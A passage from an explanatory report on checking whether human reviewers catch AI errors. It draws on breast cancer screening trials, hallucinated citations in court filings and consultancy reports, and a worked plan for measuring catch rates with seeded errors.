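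Adjudicators used 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged and discarded 1%. Magesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the adjudicators neither relied on the tool too much nor ignored it. But like an override rate, these figures don't show whether an adjudicator left a draft unchanged because it needed no changes or because they hadn't read it carefully.

The agency chose the eight participants, the AI was a small open model from 2024, and the quality team judged the questions but not whether the final benefit decisions were right. The trial is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would do. Its design is easier to reuse than its results, and a public agency was able to run it with eight adjudicators and 200 old claims.

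### What happened in breast cancer screening

Researchers have run much larger tests of people working with AI in breast cancer screening. The AI reads images and is not a language model, but combining it with human readers poses a similar problem. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard there, or with AI support.

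Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes how an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI could not clear a woman by itself. The AI-supported group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found at screening.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These resemble errors found after release, and they come to light whether or not the radiologist ever suspects a mistake. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

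| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. They could not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" matches the counts (82 with AI support and 93 without), but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

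The higher share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The percentages and the number of interval cancers imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers found but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Part of the gap may be chance, since the two groups could have started with different numbers of cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found only after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have caused harm.

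MASAI also tested a combined workflow, so it can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. It does show that an organisation can reduce human reading and then check whether an outcome that matters to patients got worse.

In a Spanish study, radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, and the AI cleared the rest. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the share of women called back for more tests rose by almost as much. The study compared two ways of reading the same women's mammograms and did not assign women at random.

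England launched a larger randomised trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. It will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial compares standard reading by two experts with using AI to replace the second reader and with using AI to sort mammograms by risk before anyone reads them. At least one person will look at every image and at least two will make the final decision, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). The researchers will also record how readers behave, including how long they spend and how many images they read in a batch. They plan to finish at the end of 2028.

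The newest trial result, from December 2026, comes from ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI picked out women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI scan. This supports using AI to decide who needs another test, but it doesn't show how well people review the AI's conclusions.

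An AI that performs well in one screening programme may perform worse in another. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 26 studies and found that the accuracy of AI used alone varied too much for a new programme to rely on the average. They recommend that each programme test the AI locally before using it, and they support using AI as a second reader or to sort cases, but not to replace radiologists.

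### When people were supposed to check

Courts expect lawyers to check the cases they cite. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions about hallucinated material in a database, which had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

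Some of these mistakes got past formal safeguards. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the other side told the court that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer who filed it admitted that he had revised it with AI without checking the citations. He then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had already adopted a policy on AI and given training to over 200 of its staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Masnick (June 2026) reports another case, in which lawyers for a campaign group replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

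Consultancies have had similar failures. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent works, and it issued a corrected version. Hale (2026) reports in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that a KPMG report about AI also contained AI hallucinations.

These cases show that a signature, a policy and a training course can all be in place when nobody has opened the cited source. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings or reports people prepared with AI and checked successfully, or how many errors went unnoticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is mostly limited to cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An invented citation that both the other side and the judge miss never enters the database.

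Most of the cases don't involve a lawyer's review, because the people in them are representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his 100 entries to self-represented people and 18% to lawyers and law firms. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, and that some entries are only suspected AI errors.

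Even the trend is hard to interpret. The database had 1,352 cases in April, but a running total can only grow. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers less than eight weeks and will probably rise as more decisions come to light. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models, but lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may mention the problem less often now that it is familiar. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, which may be right but can't be confirmed from the cases alone.

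A systematic audit avoids part of this problem because it doesn't wait for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the errors. An organisation can do the same on a small scale by looking up every reference in a random sample of its own documents.

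### A minimal plan

An office that reviews 1,000 AI-drafted letters a week could begin with four measurements:

| What to measure | How to measure it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant about five errors a week and record the results by type of error | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| False alarms | Have an expert judge every letter that reviewers flagged or changed, without knowing which version is the AI's | The expert may make the same mistake as the reviewer |
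| Time per letter | Record the typical time and the share of approvals too quick for anyone to have read the letter | Time spent is not the same as attention |
| Errors found after release | Check a random sample of sent letters against the source documents, and log complaints | People seldom complain about mistakes they don't notice or that benefit them |

The office would plant 65 errors over 13 weeks. If reviewers found 52 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 88%. If they also corrected 240 real errors, the AI probably made about 300, of which about 60 went out uncorrected.

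The sample of sent letters is a check on that estimate. If 60 of the 13,000 letters contained errors, a random sample of 300 should include one or two of them. If the sample included nine, about 390 wrong letters had probably gone out, and the real catch rate was nearer 38%. In that case, either the planted errors were too easy to catch or the reviewers weren't checking for the kind of mistake found in the sample. Even if the sample contained no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

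The other two measurements show whether the review is worth the time it takes. Suppose reviewers corrected 240 letters, but the expert found that they had also introduced errors into 90 that were right. Review would then have prevented a net 150 wrong letters. At six minutes a letter, it would have taken 1,300 hours, or almost nine hours for each wrong letter prevented. That may be a good use of time for letters that stop someone's benefits, but it probably isn't for routine reminders.

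These figures apply only to the model, the work and the reviewers that produced them. The office should therefore decide in advance what will trigger a new test:

- a new version of the model, or a change to its instructions or source documents
- a new kind of letter
- a large increase in the number of letters per reviewer
- an unexplained jump or fall in the override rate

A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, so the office should ask for notice in the contract or use a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It can also run the same small set of questions through the model each week and look for changes in the answers. When the model changes, the office needs new seeded errors based on the new model's mistakes, because reviewers who learned to spot the old model's errors might miss the new ones.
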